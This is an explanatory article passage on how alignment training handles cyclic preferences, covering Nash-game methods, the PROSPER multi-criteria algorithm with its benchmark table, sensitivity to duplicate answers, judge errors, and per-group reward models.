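*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) also describes a guarantee about average satisfaction. Suppose each rater's satisfaction with an answer is a number from 0 to 1, and a difference of d between two answers gives log-odds of ηd that the rater picks the more satisfying one. For large η, the best possible average satisfaction is at most about η/2 times what the game delivers. No method that gets one comparison from each rater can guarantee a better ratio. For a reward model without a penalty, the worst-case ratio is at least about η. Both figures are worst cases, and the typical difference could be much smaller.

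The game can't always produce the distribution of answers a developer wants, though. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) cites a proof that no smooth, learnable way of turning pairwise preferences into payoffs can guarantee, in general, that a chosen target distribution is the only equilibrium.

### Several criteria at once

Judges often assess answers against a checklist, and combining the items into one verdict can create cyclic preferences. Judging each item separately doesn't eliminate the cycles, so Zhang and colleagues wanted a training objective that allows several criteria, even when the preferences on each one are cyclic.

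The original game doesn't extend easily to this case. Suppose X always beats Y on accuracy, Y always beats X on clarity, and the model's score is its win rate on whichever criterion it does worse on. If the opponent commits to a mixture of X and Y first, the model can copy it and tie on both criteria, scoring 1/2. If the model commits first, its best choice is an even mixture. The opponent can then always give X, which lowers the model's win rate on accuracy, and so its score, to 1/4. With one criterion, the score is 1/2 whoever commits first, and the proof that self-play works depends on this.

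Zhang and colleagues' solution is the Maximum Entropy Blackwell Winner, named partly after the mathematician David Blackwell. It is the model with the best result when an opponent chooses both the criterion and its own answers, but pays a penalty for moving far from the original model. For each prompt, the result is

V(π) = the minimum, over criteria k and opponents π′, of P_k(π beats π′) + β × KL(π′, π₀),

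where KL measures how far the opponent has moved from the original model π₀. The penalty means that a formula gives the opponent's best strategy, which is to take the original model's answers and make those that the model struggles to beat more likely. The developer therefore doesn't need to train a second model.

The PROSPER algorithm samples answers from the current and original models and has a judge compare them on every item. It then finds the item on which the current model does worst and rewards answers that do well on it, with extra weight on beating the original model's strongest answers.

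They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way, with Qwen3-14B as the judge. The main comparison was with RLCF, an existing method that combines the checklist scores into one reward. They also tested two simpler versions of PROSPER. GPT-5-mini judged the final models on two benchmarks:

| Model | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.4 | 37.1 | 25.3 |
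| RLCF | 42.5 | 41.4 | 17.2 |
| PROSPER, one verdict for the whole checklist | 44.2 | 55.3 | 38.2 |
| PROSPER, fixed opponent | 47.6 | 51.2 | 33.6 |
| PROSPER | 49.2 | 55.4 | 37.6 |

Using separate criteria improved the score on Arena-Hard but made almost no difference on AlpacaEval. Letting the opponent adapt added 1.6 points on Arena-Hard and about 4 on AlpacaEval. The average score on five tests of other abilities fell from 72.6 to 71.7.

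The lead over RLCF is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues reimplemented RLCF to match their own training set-up. The version its developers released scored 28.1 on the length-corrected test, well above the 17.2 in the table. RLCF also scores each answer separately, whereas PROSPER's judge sees two answers side by side. Either difference could explain more of the lead than the handling of cycles does. Comparing the gains on prompts with and without cycles would help to show how much the handling of cycles contributes.

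### Copies and unused answers

The game handles exact copies better than a reward model does. Suppose we add an identical copy of C to the data in the first example. The win rates now add up to 1.5 for A and 1.6 for each copy of C, so a Bradley–Terry fit ranks C first instead of A. In the game, A and B keep their weights of 1/7 and 2/7, and the two copies of C share the remaining 4/7.

Near-copies are less predictable, and Halpern and colleagues note that adding one can change the solution however close the copy is. If raters prefer the new version of C to the old one 51% of the time and judge both the same way against other answers, the new version gets all of C's 4/7 probability. This is harmless because the two versions say nearly the same thing, but a near-tie between different answers is more serious. If B beats A 50.1% of the time, the solution is always B. Adding a version of A that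 ties with A and beats B 50.1% of the time reduces B's probability to zero.

The penalty in Nash learning makes such jumps smaller. With β = 0.05, a difference of 0.001 in win rate changes the odds between two answers by only 2%. Halpern and colleagues describe a method for making reward models more resistant to copies. It gives an answer less weight in the fit if many similar ones surround it, though this requires choosing a measure of similarity.

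Removing an answer that has no weight in the solution does not change the solution. In another example from Liu and colleagues, three answers each have a weight of one-third, and a fourth has none because it beats this mixture only four times in nine. If the fourth answer is removed, the weights stay the same because each of the other three still ties with the mixture.

Removing an answer that the solution does use can change the solution completely. Without A, the first example has only B and C, and B beats C 60% of the time, so the solution is always B. Adding A back raises C's share from zero to 4/7, which violates regularity and therefore IIA. A model trained to accommodate a cycle can thus have a menu effect built into its goal. Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe maximal lotteries as independent of irrelevant alternatives, but they mean a probabilistic form of Arrow's principle, which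 restricts which of the voters' preferences can affect a choice. It doesn't require the odds between two answers to stay the same when other answers are added or removed.

### Menus, errors and individual users

The methods also assume that raters' preferences between two answers don't depend on what else they have seen. Replacing the reward model with a preference model solves the problem of cycles but not of decoys. A preference model takes only two answers at a time as input, so it can't represent a rater whose choice between them changes when a decoy is also on the screen.

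The game also treats a judge's mistake the same way as a genuine cycle. Suppose A is really the best answer in the first example, and C beats A only because the judge likes C's confident tone. The game would train the model to give A one time in seven and C more than half the time. A reward model would have put A first. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) notes that Nash methods train against a fixed preference model, and that optimising harder against an imperfect measure can raise the measured score while true quality falls.

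A mixture that is fair to a population may also suit no individual user. With Condorcet's three groups, the game's solution gives each answer a third of the time, so every user gets their favourite answer a third of the time and their least favourite just as often. If there were a fourth answer that every group ranked second, this compromise would beat each of the others two to one, and the model would always give it. Without such an answer, someone who asks the same medical question twice could get conflicting recommendations only because the raters disagreed.

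### Removing the inconsistency first

The other approach is to remove cycles before training, which is clearly better when they come from noise or position bias. Asking the judge several times and in both orders takes more compute, but it removes cycles that are unrelated to which answer is good. However, when Zhang and colleagues averaged five verdicts per item as well as both orders, their judge still had cycles on some items.

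When the cycle comes from disagreement between people, a developer can train a separate reward model for each group of raters. In Condorcet's example, each group's preferences are consistent, so three reward models would represent them perfectly. If the developer knew which group a user belonged to, the system could give that user their favourite answer every time instead of a third of the time. Otherwise, it could show several answers and let the user choose.

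Groups of raters with similar preferences can be hard to find. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per rater can't distinguish people who are all indifferent from people who are evenly split between strong opposing views. Under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the types of rater, so developers should collect at least two from each person and record who made them. However, serving each user's own preferences may narrow the information they see and reinforce what they already believe.

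Fitting separate reward models to different groups of raters can't account for every cycle. The three win rates in the first example average 73%, and no mix of groups with consistent preferences could produce an average above two-thirds. A developer who saw such rates should check for faulty judging or for criteria that change from one pair to the next before training a model to reproduce them.

The game is most useful in the cases that remain after these checks, where people with stable views disagree, the system can't tell which of them it is serving, and no answer beats all the others. Even then, the set of answers the raters compared limits how good its solution can be.
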